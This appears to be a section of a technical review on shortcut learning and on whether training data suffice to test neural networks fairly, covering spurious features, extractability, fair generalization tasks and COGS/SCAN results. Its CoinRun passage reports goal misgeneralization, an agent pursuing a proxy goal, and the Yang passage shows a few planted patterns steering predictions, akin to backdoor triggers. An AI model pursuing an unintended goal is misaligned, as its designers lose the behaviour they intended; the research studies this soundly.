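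The figures for *p* = 100 percent also assume that the learner treats a combination it has never seen as impossible. A common remedy is to add one imaginary example of each colour to each class. With 1,000 real examples per class, a misleading colour then favours the wrong class by odds of 1,001 to 1 instead of unlimited odds, and shape wins whenever the detector is more than about 98.3 percent reliable. The learner with clear and unclear images would again score about 75 percent. The pretrained networks' use of shape about half the time at *p* = 100 percent is therefore compatible with a probabilistic learner, provided that the learner gives unseen combinations some probability.

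### Explicit symbols can have the wrong meaning

The naive Bayes example assumes that the learner's symbols stand for the right things. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) show in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that this assumption can fail even in systems that reason with explicit concepts. They study neuro-symbolic predictors, in which a neural network detects concepts in the input and logical rules derive the answer from them. The training data usually give only the final answer, so the network has to learn the concepts without labels for them.

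In one example, a self-driving car must stop if the light is red or there are pedestrians on the road. A red-light detector that also reports every pedestrian as a red light leads to the right decision every time. If engineers reuse the detector in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will ignore pedestrians too.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of such solutions. In a simplified version of this case, one can count them by hand. Two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian", give four possible situations. The detector must report the empty road with no red light correctly, because no other report leads to "go". It can report each of the other three situations as any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 detectors that lead to the right decision in every situation, and only one of them has the intended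 concepts. More examples of the same kind don't help, because all 27 fit every possible example.

The naive Bayes defence proves that a learner can have a concept and still fail the colour test. It doesn't show that a network that fails has the concept. The network may just as well have an internal symbol for "dax" that partly means "red", and the test doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

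### How much reliance is too much?

If a perfectly good learner may use colour, the amount of reliance matters more than the fact of it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* proposes a way to measure the excess:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

"Reliance" compares how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut with how closely they follow the core feature (the target feature in this report). The optimal classifier is the best possible one for data like the training data. A positive bias means the network uses the shortcut more than the statistics justify.

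The experiments used artificial data with two noisy features, so that the optimal classifier was known exactly. The core feature predicted the class correctly 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut was equally or less reliable. The experimenters made the shortcut easier for the network to extract, or more "available", by multiplying its size in the input by up to 64. When the two features were equally reliable, the networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the shortcut even though it was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In a related experiment, a residual network classified images by the colour of a large circle rather than the colour of a smaller square, even when the square's colour predicted the class better.

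Linear classifiers showed relatively little bias toward the more available feature, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one. As described earlier, a linear classifier uses whichever of two features has the larger scale when the two always agree in training. Here they often disagreed, so the data gave a linear classifier enough information to weigh them properly. Networks with nonlinear layers had the same information and still relied too much on the more available feature, which is hard to describe as rational use of evidence.

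The pretrained networks in the colour test don't obviously have this fault. At *p* = 99 percent, they used colour too little compared with the naive Bayes learner whose detector is 98 percent reliable everywhere, but too much compared with one whose detector is 99.9 percent reliable. Testers can make this comparison on artificial images because they know how the data were generated, but nobody knows what the optimal classifier would do with ordinary photographs.

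### Extractability and evidence

Pretrained language models offer a more direct way to separate having a feature from using it, because researchers can measure how easily a model detects the feature and then check whether the model uses it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT, a 2018 language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT wrongly concluded that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", since the two contain the same words. BERT had a better feature available, because probes could recover who did what to whom from its internal states with more than 90 percent accuracy. Its training data also gave some reason to use that feature, because 10 percent of the examples with this kind of overlap were not genuine implications, though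 the other 90 percent were.

They proposed that which feature a model relies on depends on how easily it can extract each one and how much evidence in the training data separates them. With one target feature and one spurious feature, there are four kinds of example.

| | Spurious feature present | Spurious feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Target feature present** | Both: label is "yes" | Target only: label is "yes" |
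| **Target feature absent** | Spurious only: label is "no" | Neither: label is "no" |

A training set containing only "both" and "neither" examples is ambiguous, because either feature alone predicts every label. Lovering and colleagues added "spurious only" examples and measured the evidence against the spurious feature by the proportion of these examples in the training set.

They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the model's representations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, each time using a classifier trained on the blocks already sent. Sending a label takes −log₂ *q* bits, where *q* is the probability the classifier gives that label, so a label given probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits and one given probability 0.5 takes 1 bit. The total is small if the classifier quickly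 learns to detect the feature. The relative extractability of the target feature is the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature, so a high value means that the target is easier to extract.

They first trained small networks on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the spurious feature. One target feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect as the number 2, and its labels took about 0.3 kilobits to transmit. Another was whether the first number equalled the last, and its labels took about 398 kilobits. A plain list of all 200,000 labels takes 200 kilobits, so for most of the transmission, encoding this feature's labels with the classifiers took more bits than listing them. When the target was the number 1, the network stopped using the number 2 once "spurious only" examples made up 0.1 percent of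 the training set. When the target was the match between first and last, the network kept making mistakes even when these examples made up a large part of the training set.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of target and spurious features. In one pair, the target was the rule that words like "ever" need the right kind of negative context, and the spurious feature was the presence of a word like "no" or "not". "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both features, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the spurious one and is ungrammatical. For each pair, they found the smallest share of "spurious only" examples the model needed in training to become almost perfect. The easier the target was to extract, the smaller this share, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, a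 language model from Google. For some pairs in which the target was the easier feature, the models used it even when the training data gave no reason to prefer it.

This result counts against treating reliance on a spurious feature as proof that a concept is missing. BERT and T5 learned all 20 target features with over 99 percent accuracy when no spurious feature competed with them. Whether they used a target feature in the ambiguous task depended on how hard it was to extract compared with the spurious one. Lovering and colleagues describe this as one feature hiding another, but say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. One way to test this would be to make a feature easier to extract through extra training before the task and see whether the model then uses it more.

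"Both", "neither" and "spurious only" examples rule out the spurious feature as the rule, but they fit "yes if the target is present" and "yes if the target and the spurious feature are both present" equally well. Distinguishing these two rules requires "target only" examples. Such sentences were often difficult to construct for the grammatical tasks, and the test sets had none. A near-perfect score on those tasks shows that the model no longer relies on the spurious feature alone, but it may still require that feature to answer yes. In the number sequences, where the test did include "target only" examples, the networks learned to detect every target when the spurious feature was also present but sometimes failed when it was absent.

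Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a system receives a reward for what it does instead of a correct answer to copy. They rewarded GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for continuing a film review in a positive tone if the prompt contained a target feature, and in a negative tone if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. As in the earlier study, targets that were harder to extract needed more counterexamples. GPT-2 earned high rewards on "spurious only" prompts with no counterexamples for the easiest targets, but three harder targets needed 1, 5 and 50 percent.

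More counterexamples helped on "target only" prompts in the rating task, but for most of the harder targets GPT-2 did not learn what to do when the target appeared alone. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to handle each familiar combination separately, or picked up some other feature. With the hardest target and many counterexamples, it also did badly on prompts with both features, possibly because it had learned to respond as though the target was never there. The researchers left out runs that had not learned to handle prompts with neither feature, and they tried only one spurious feature at a time, so the results cover fairly clean cases.

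*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extractability is harder to apply when a model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A model learning this way still prefers some features over others. According to Cruz and colleagues, the paper found that GPT-3 tended to read ambiguous labels as marking sentiment rather than topic. Simple explanations in the prompt could steer such preferences, so failure on an ambiguous prompt is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept.

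### Learning a feature before learning to use it

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tracked both when a network acquires a feature and when it starts to use it. They pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, three for each amount, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

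Each of their 20 tasks paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. For example, the model might have to sort sentences into two groups, one where every sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and one where no sentence had either feature. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. Warstadt and colleagues scored the answers from 1, if the model always followed the linguistic feature, to −1, if it always followed the surface feature.

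They also ran a control task for each feature, in which that feature alone determined the label. A model that failed the control for "-ing" verbs could hardly show a preference for that feature, so they excluded its results on tasks that used it. The test sentences used different templates from the training sentences, which made it harder to succeed by memorising. Most models, including many with little pretraining, passed nearly all the controls. The exceptions were the controls for recognising adjectives and a particular sentence construction, on which models pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly.

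The preference for linguistic features took much more pretraining to appear. On fully ambiguous training data, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public RoBERTa followed the linguistic feature with any regularity, though it often didn't.

To see how firm these preferences were, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the training data with examples that fit only the linguistic feature. They call this inoculation. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100 examples.

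| Words of pretraining | Dose at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly there with no inoculation |

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Most models ignored sentence length even without inoculation, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. Without inoculation, the public RoBERTa usually relied on the linguistic feature rather than the word "the", even though "the" predicted every training label.

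A tester who ran only the ambiguous tasks would conclude that a model with 100 million words of pretraining doesn't have the concept of an "-ing" main verb. But the model passes the control task, which contradicts this conclusion. Fine-tuning on the control task could have taught the model the feature, so passing may show only that the model can learn it easily. Even so, the result rules out the simplest explanation of the failures, that the model is unable to learn the feature. Whether the model "has the concept" then depends on whether having a concept includes being inclined to use it. Someone who could identify cows when asked, but who sorted new photographs by the amount of grass whenever both rules fitted the earlier examples, would have an odd but real grasp of "cow".

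These results come from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which are small by the standards of 2026, when large models learn from trillions of words. If the trend in the table continued, large models should need fewer counterexamples to rely on a linguistic feature, but this extrapolates from a few grammatical and surface features. Large models could still rely on shortcuts, and the 2026 warning about backgrounds mentioned earlier concerns large vision-language models. However, the naive Bayes learner would also rely on the background when an object is ambiguous.

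### Spurious patterns learned from one to three examples

The evidence so far concerns spurious features that appear in many or all training examples, but very rare ones can matter too. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern, such as a small square in a corner or faint random noise, to a few training images from one class. They then added the pattern to test images and measured how often it raised the predicted probability of that class by more than one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten handwritten digits.

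The networks needed only one to three examples among 50,000 or more to learn the connection for the strongest noise pattern. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had more effect than small ones. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. It stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 percent across all the networks trained on handwritten digits.

These networks recognise digits about as well as before, but they have also learned to rely on a spurious pattern, which affects their answers only when it is present. It would therefore be strange to say that they had failed to learn what a zero looks like. A network can rely on a spurious feature and still have learned the target feature well.

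Comparison with the naive Bayes learner justifies this behaviour less well than it justifies following a colour that is right 99 percent of the time. If a pattern occurs in three of about 6,000 zeros and in none of the other digits, adding one imaginary example of the pattern to each class gives odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of zero. That should make almost no difference when the picture clearly shows a seven. However, the strongest noise pattern also obscures the image, and it lowered accuracy even for networks trained without it, so some of the effect may come from weaker evidence about the digit.

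Yang and colleagues found similar effects with natural backgrounds. They removed every photograph with a certain setting, such as autumn, from a training set, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs were enough to make a pretrained network misclassify significantly more of the other objects in that setting as that kind of object. A tester who checks only for common correlations could easily overlook ten photographs among tens of thousands.

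### The coin at the end of the level

In other cases, the harsher reading looks right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still played competently, so it had not simply broken down on unfamiliar levels. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the network keeps its skills but acts as though it had a different goal from the one its designers intended.

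A raw score can hide this, because an agent running to the right will often bump into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A baseline agent that ignores the coin got it in 55.50 percent. The difference might come entirely from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often.

Because the coin was always at the end of the level during training, "get the coin" and "go right" were rewarded equally, so the test alone shows little beyond which one the agent learned. But Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. If the network had learned that the coin was the goal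 but relied more on the far right as a guide, the estimates should have changed at least somewhat when a coin was in view. It is therefore unlikely that the network had learned "the coin is the goal" but gave it less weight. The network may still have encoded the coin somewhere without using it.

The critic's estimates were also an unreliable guide to the agent's behavior. They peaked just before the wall at the end of the level, which suggests that the critic had learned to value the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a tester who examined only one of them would have been wrong about the other.

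In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour rather than shape. The training mazes fitted "yellow thing" as well as "line", though the agent's choice would look like a failure to someone who had meant it to learn "line".

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the resulting agent was far more likely to go for it, and randomizing a larger share helped further. This shows that the same kind of network could learn to pursue the coin, but not that the original agent had learned to, since the agents that met random coins had a different training history. In this respect it is weaker evidence than a control task on an already pretrained model.

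Agents also need more variation in training for some tasks than for others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found slower improvement as they placed the cheese in a wider area around the corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large, even though any widening meant the cheese was not always there.

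## When has a network been given enough data to be tested fairly?

In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards, so no learner could have worked out from the rewards which one the designers meant. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) argues that testers should rule out this problem before they blame a model, because a failure may be due to training data from which no model could have learned the generalization. The paper formally defines a fair training set, so that testers can prove that the data were sufficient.

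### A lookup table as the yardstick

The definition applies to tasks that break down into steps. For example, working out (2 + 3) × 4 means adding 2 and 3, then multiplying the result by 4. Geiger and colleagues describe such a task as a tree. The leaves are the parts of the input, and at each branching point a function takes the results from below and passes its own result up. The function at the top gives the answer.

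They then define a very simple baseline learner. It is given the tree from the start, and each training example includes the correct result at every branching point as well as the final answer. For each function, the learner records every input it sees and the matching output in a table. It has no answer for an input missing from that table. A training set is fair if this learner can solve the whole task after training on it.

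A network has been given enough data to be tested fairly when its training examples cover every input that each function in the task can receive. This usually takes far fewer examples than the task contains. If *a*, *b* and *c* are single digits, there are 1,000 problems of the form (*a* + *b*) × *c*. The addition table has 100 entries, and the multiplication table has 190, because the sum can be anything from 0 to 18 and *c* can take ten values. A set of 190 carefully chosen problems covers every entry in both tables, and the learner can then solve the other 810.

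Training a model on all 1,000 problems makes the test fair but easy, because the model could pass by memorising the answers. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest training sets that still made the test fair.

### Four sentences out of eight

Their worked example uses eight sentences of logic. Each has the form "if A then B", where A is true (T) or false (F), and B is a truth value with an operator in front of it. The operator is either "not" or an identity operator that leaves the value unchanged, which one can call "same". An "if…then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Four of the eight sentences are enough for training:

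| Training sentence | Result of the operator | Result of "if…then" |
|---|---|---|
| if T then same F | same F is F | if T then F is F |
| if T then not F | not F is T | if T then T is T |
| if F then not T | not T is F | if F then F is T |
| if F then same T | same T is T | if F then T is T |

The middle column contains all four entries the learner needs for the operators, and the last column contains all four for "if…then". The learner can therefore evaluate a sentence it has never seen, such as "if T then not T". The third row gives "not T is F" and the first row gives "if T then F is F", so the sentence is false. The learner can evaluate the other three test sentences the same way.

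Removing "if F then not T" from the training set leaves no sentence whose first and second parts are both false. Two rules for "if…then" then fit the data: the intended one, and a rival under which the whole sentence is true exactly when its second part is true. The test sentence "if F then same F" is true under the intended rule and false under the rival. The removed sentence was also the only one that negated a true value, so "not" could now be an operator that always returns T. A learner that chose the wrong rule in both cases would fit the training data perfectly but get half of the test sentences wrong.

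### Comparing two sentences

The main experiment used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock", provided that large rocks exist.

Here the functions compute how phrases in the two sentences are related. "Large rock" is narrower than "rock". With "some" in front of both, the narrower phrase still entails the broader one, since anyone who kicks some large rock kicks some rock. "No" reverses the direction, because anyone who kicks no rock kicks no large rock. A fair training set has to include each pair of words like "some" and "no" with every relation that can hold between the phrases after them.

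By this standard, Geiger and colleagues judged some earlier tests unfair because they leave the baseline learner with gaps in its tables. In 2013, Samuel Bowman proposed one test that held out every example that combined a particular pair of quantifiers (words such as "all" and "no") with a particular relation, and another that held out every example of a particular pair. In 2018, Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema held out the examples that depend on De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, by which "not all dogs bark" means the same as "some dogs do not bark".

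However, the gaps depend on how finely the tester divides the task. Geiger and colleagues worked out many of the entries for "no" and "not every" by treating "no" as "not some" and combining the entries for "not", "some" and "every". A learner that divided the words this way might fill some of the gaps in the earlier tests. Those tests are unfair to a learner that treats "no" as a word without parts, but this doesn't mean that no model could pass them.

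### How the models did, then and later

The tree for the inference task covers more than 10²⁶ pairs of sentences. Geiger and colleagues trained the models on 500,000 of these pairs, drawn from a minimal fair set, and tested them on 10,000 others. They checked that the baseline learner found a perfect solution from the training data. They also gave the networks the correct relation for every pair of matching phrases, because the baseline learner has that information.

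| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word representations | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| A separate tree for each sentence | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Recurrent network, which reads word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Recurrent network with attention between the sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| One joint tree for both sentences | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| One joint tree with a more flexible way of combining phrases | 99.9% | 90.3% |

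The three answers were equally common, so guessing would score 33 percent. The first recurrent network learned its training data almost perfectly and still got nearly half of the test wrong. Doubling the size of the word representations made almost no difference, and Geiger and colleagues attributed the errors to the architecture. Three of the four standard models compress each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing sentences, but the task requires comparing them phrase by phrase.

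The "fair" test put the standard models at a disadvantage. The baseline learner was given the joint tree, but a recurrent network had to discover it with only the phrase labels as a hint. The networks with a joint tree are the clearest evidence of failure because they had the same tree and labels as the baseline learner and still did worse than a lookup table.

When Geiger and colleagues withheld the labels for the phrases, all the models failed the hardest version of the test. The researchers had expected this, because the baseline learner can't fill its tables without those labels. In the easiest version, where the training set contained a lot of redundant information, the networks with a joint tree scored perfectly with or without the labels. So a network can sometimes succeed with data that don't meet the definition, though here it may have done so largely by memorising.

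The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* reported 88.5 percent on the same hardest split for a fine-tuned BERT, which has no built-in tree for the task, and 46.3 percent for a recurrent network. Both models had the phrase labels. BERT's result disproved the idea that only a specially designed network could do well, but it doesn't show whether the architecture or the pretraining made the difference. Pretraining gave BERT information about English that was not in the fair training set.

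Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) then brought BERT to nearly 100 percent accuracy in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They replaced part of BERT's internal state for one pair of sentences with the same part from another pair, and trained it to give the answer a logic program would give after the same replacement. This pushed BERT to store the relation between the two verb phrases in a chosen place and use it.

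Recent results on syllogisms, a simpler kind of logic, are mixed. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 large language models and found that some, but not all, were perfect at the symbolic form of the task. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models trained on simple syllogistic inferences handled recursion reasonably well but had trouble with new combinations. These studies used different tasks and training data, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2019 scores.

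### Sufficient for one learner, necessary for none

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) point out an ambiguity in the definition. Geiger and colleagues first call full coverage of every function's inputs "sufficient for fairness", but soon afterwards call it a "minimal requirement" and use it to reject other people's tests. If it is only sufficient, a test that lacks it may still be fair.

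Asking which learner the data must be sufficient for clears up part of this confusion. For the baseline learner, full coverage is sufficient, and it is also necessary whenever the task uses every entry in the tables, because the learner can't fill a gap. A learner that makes more assumptions than the baseline can manage with less data, while one that makes fewer needs more. For example, a learner that has no tree and treats the eight logic sentences as unrelated items learns nothing from the four training sentences about the other four. It can label those in 2⁴ = 16 ways, all consistent with its training data. So a training set that is fair for a learner given the tree is unfair for this one.

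A vision experiment in Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper shows how much can depend on one assumption. Each image was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right corner, and other digits were missing from the two bottom corners. A residual network scored 99 percent in training and 0 percent on the test, even when it was also given labels for all four digits.

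A lookup table for the final step has no entry for a 1 in the top right corner, so this test is unfair by the 2019 definition. A person would probably pass it anyway, by assuming that a 1 means the same thing in every corner. The network's original training gave it no basis for this assumption. When the researchers built the assumption into the training by swapping quarters of the images between corners and labelling the results correctly, the network scored 91 percent. Their method of swapping internal states scored 94 percent when it swapped them between corners, but 0.1 percent when it kept each state in its own corner.

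*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) applies this approach to language tests. It examines which distinctions a learner would have to ignore for the test answers to be compatible with the training data. This seems more useful than just calling a test "unfair", because testers can then discuss whether a reasonable learner would ignore those distinctions.

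Requiring full coverage would also exclude tests that people pass. Moisio and colleagues call the definition too strict partly because readers can understand sentence structures they have never seen in a given position. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) invokes Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which is that children learn the grammar of their language even though what they hear doesn't determine it. On this view, children must prefer some of the grammars that fit what they hear to others that also fit.

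When several rules fit the training data, the 2019 definition classifies the data as unfair but doesn't specify which rule a learner should prefer. Testing whether a network generalises as people do requires data of this kind, so the tester has to justify the preferred rule on other grounds. A failure then shows that the network's inductive bias differs from people's, but not that the network is unable to learn the concept.

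### Why the steps need labels

In the logic example, labels for the operators' results provide a surprising amount of the information a learner needs. Suppose a learner has the tree and the four training sentences, but sees only whether each whole sentence is true. It has to fill in four entries for the operators and four for "if…then", each with T or F, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of tables. Twelve of them fit the training data, and only two of those twelve get all the test sentences right.

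One of these two is the intended solution. In the other, "same" reverses a truth value, "not" leaves it unchanged, and the table for "if…then" is altered to compensate. This solution also gets all eight whole sentences right, so no further data of this kind could rule it out. But a tester who took out its "not" and used it elsewhere would find that it doesn't negate anything. The red-light detector that also reports pedestrians has the same fault.

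Marconato and colleagues, who described that detector, also tested three kinds of neuro-symbolic system. In one task, the input consists of three concepts, each present or absent, and the answer is whether the number present is odd. The systems had this rule built in and saw every possible combination in training. Even so, a system can map each of the eight combinations to any of the four that give the same answer, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to be right every time. The researchers trained 30 near-optimal models of each kind, and all of them had learned unintended concepts.

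The proportion fell to zero when Marconato and colleagues restricted the architecture so that each learned concept depended on only one real concept. Complete concept labels for every combination also leave only the intended solution. Both remedies require the tester to know in advance what the concepts are. This is easy with invented tasks, but hard with something like "cow", where few people would agree on a list of parts or on how they combine.

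### When colour always matches the class

The colour test from *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* shows what the definition can and can't be used to decide. No two raw images are exactly alike, so a lookup table is useful only after the images have been described by their properties. There are 18 combinations of layout, shape and edge style, and 18 colours. If the last function in the tree maps each pair of combination and colour to a name, its table has 18 × 18 = 324 entries.

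When every dax is red and every other class has its own colour, the training images fill only 18 of these entries, so the training set is unfair. If the tester leaves colour out of the tree, the same training set becomes fair, because the table then has only 18 entries and the training images fill them all. But leaving colour out assumes that it doesn't matter, which is what the network has to find out. Including colour is therefore the better choice for a network that receives colour as input.

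With that larger table, we can also calculate how the baseline learner would do at milder levels of bias, assuming that it identifies every property correctly and trains on 1,000 images per class. If 90 percent of the images have their class's colour, the other 100 images per class fill nearly all the remaining entries, and the training set is almost perfectly fair. If 99 percent do, only about ten daxes have another colour, spread over 17 possible colours. The learner would then have entries for just under half of the 324 combinations and would get about 48 percent of the test images right.

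The pretrained networks scored 75 percent at that level, and about half when colour and class always matched, where the lookup table would score 5.6 percent. They did better than the lookup table, the learner used to define fairness, because they applied what they had learned about some combinations of shape and colour to others. The lookup table's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a network can learn from the same images.

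With 10,000 images per class, even the 99 percent condition would be almost completely fair, since each class would have about 100 images in other colours. Yet the naive Bayes learner whose shape detector is right 98 percent of the time would still follow the colour and fail, even though it was built to have the concepts. The baseline learner avoids this only because it never misidentifies a shape and ignores how often each combination occurs. A network has to learn from noisy images in which some combinations are rare, so it can have the concept and still fail a test whose training set is provably fair.

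## How do the amount and variety of training examples change the result?

The definition of a fair training set covers whether the data contain each piece of information a learner needs, but not how often each piece appears or how many other pieces of the same kind the data include. Both can change a network's score a great deal. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a network has to combine familiar parts in a new way. People do this all the time. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it.

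### New words and new structures

Much of this research uses two artificial datasets. In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, a network translates commands into actions. For example, "look opposite left twice" becomes "turn left, turn left, look, turn left, turn left, look". In one well-known version, "jump" appears in the training data only as a one-word command, and the network must then translate longer commands that contain it.

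Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to ordinary English. Their task is to turn a sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what to what. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counting from zero, and the star stands for "the". In words, x1 is a hedgehog, x4 is the cake, and x2 is an event in which the hedgehog eats the cake. An answer counts as correct only if the whole formula matches.

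COGS deliberately leaves certain word uses and sentence structures out of its 24,155 training examples, then tests them with 21 groups of 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen of the groups test lexical generalization, in which a familiar word appears in a kind of sentence where the network has never seen it. For instance, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training and always an object in the test. The other three groups test structural generalization, in which the arrangement of phrases is itself new. In one, phrases such as "on the plate", which describe only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), describe subjects instead ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two contain phrases or clauses nested more deeply than in any training sentence.

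Kim and Linzen trained small recurrent networks and Transformers (the type of network behind today's large language models) from scratch. On new sentences of familiar kinds, the networks were right 96 to 99 percent of the time. On sentences of kinds left out of training, they averaged 16 to 35 percent, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across runs that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. Kim and Linzen found that the networks had more trouble with structures than with words, and concluded that better results would require a stronger built-in bias towards structure.

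In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) found the same divide in pretrained models. They fine-tuned T5 and BART on COGS and compared them with two parsers that build a tree for the sentence before producing the formula.

| | 18 lexical groups | Phrase moves from object to subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 91% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
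| T5 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Tree-building parser (Liu and colleagues) | 99% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Tree-building parser (Weißenhorn and colleagues) | 100% | 78% | 100% | 99% |

T5 averaged 83 percent over all 21 groups, but 18 of those groups are lexical, so a network that was perfect on words and always wrong on structures would average 86 percent.

Sentence length doesn't explain the zeros in the object-to-subject column, because those test sentences are no longer than the training sentences. Given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 produced a formula in which the baby screams the tray. Yao and Koller also tried the simpler task of labelling each word's part of speech. T5 again scored 0 percent on the object-to-subject sentences, while a table of each word's most common label scored 92 percent. Yao and Koller concluded that networks of this kind have a general weakness in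 structural generalization. According to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025), Petty and colleagues found in 2024 that Transformers stayed near zero on the structural groups even with up to 32 layers.

### Counting constructions instead of sentences

Moisio and colleagues think the problem these studies blamed on the Transformer comes from a peculiarity of the data. COGS has about 400 nouns that behave alike, which gives a network ample evidence for treating a new noun the same way. But it has only three kinds of noun phrase: a name ("Alice"), a simple phrase ("a cat") and a phrase with a preposition ("a cat on a mat"), which never appears as a subject. A network would have to infer from these three that all noun phrases are interchangeable.

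The relevant property is called type diversity. For a grammatical type, such as the noun phrase, it is the number of different constructions in the training data that build expressions of that type. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one construction because the same rule builds both. "A cat on a mat" counts as another. Swapping in new words therefore adds sentences without increasing the type diversity of noun phrases.

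SCAN has only four ordinary verbs, and neural networks originally did badly on "jump". Patel and colleagues showed in 2022 that Transformers scored almost perfectly once the training data contained more verbs. Moisio and colleagues predicted that adding more noun-phrase constructions would have the same effect for noun phrases.

To test this, they added constructions to COGS one after another and trained 12 Transformers on each version. All the scores below are for sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject, a structure that never appeared in training.

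| Added to the training data (each row includes those above) | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but more sentences of the old kinds | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| Participial phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| Participial phrases in objects too | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| Plurals | 69.3% | 12.7 |
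| Verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| Two artificial noun-phrase constructions | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The first row is a control for the amount of data. The added constructions made the largest training set 60 percent longer, so Moisio and colleagues lengthened the original set by the same amount, using copies of its sentences with different words substituted. Accuracy barely changed, going from 2.1 percent to 1.7 percent.

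Adding verb tenses is another control, because it adds variety to the data but not to the noun phrases. It raised accuracy by only four points. With 12 networks in each row and standard deviations this large, the standard error of that difference is nearly five points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

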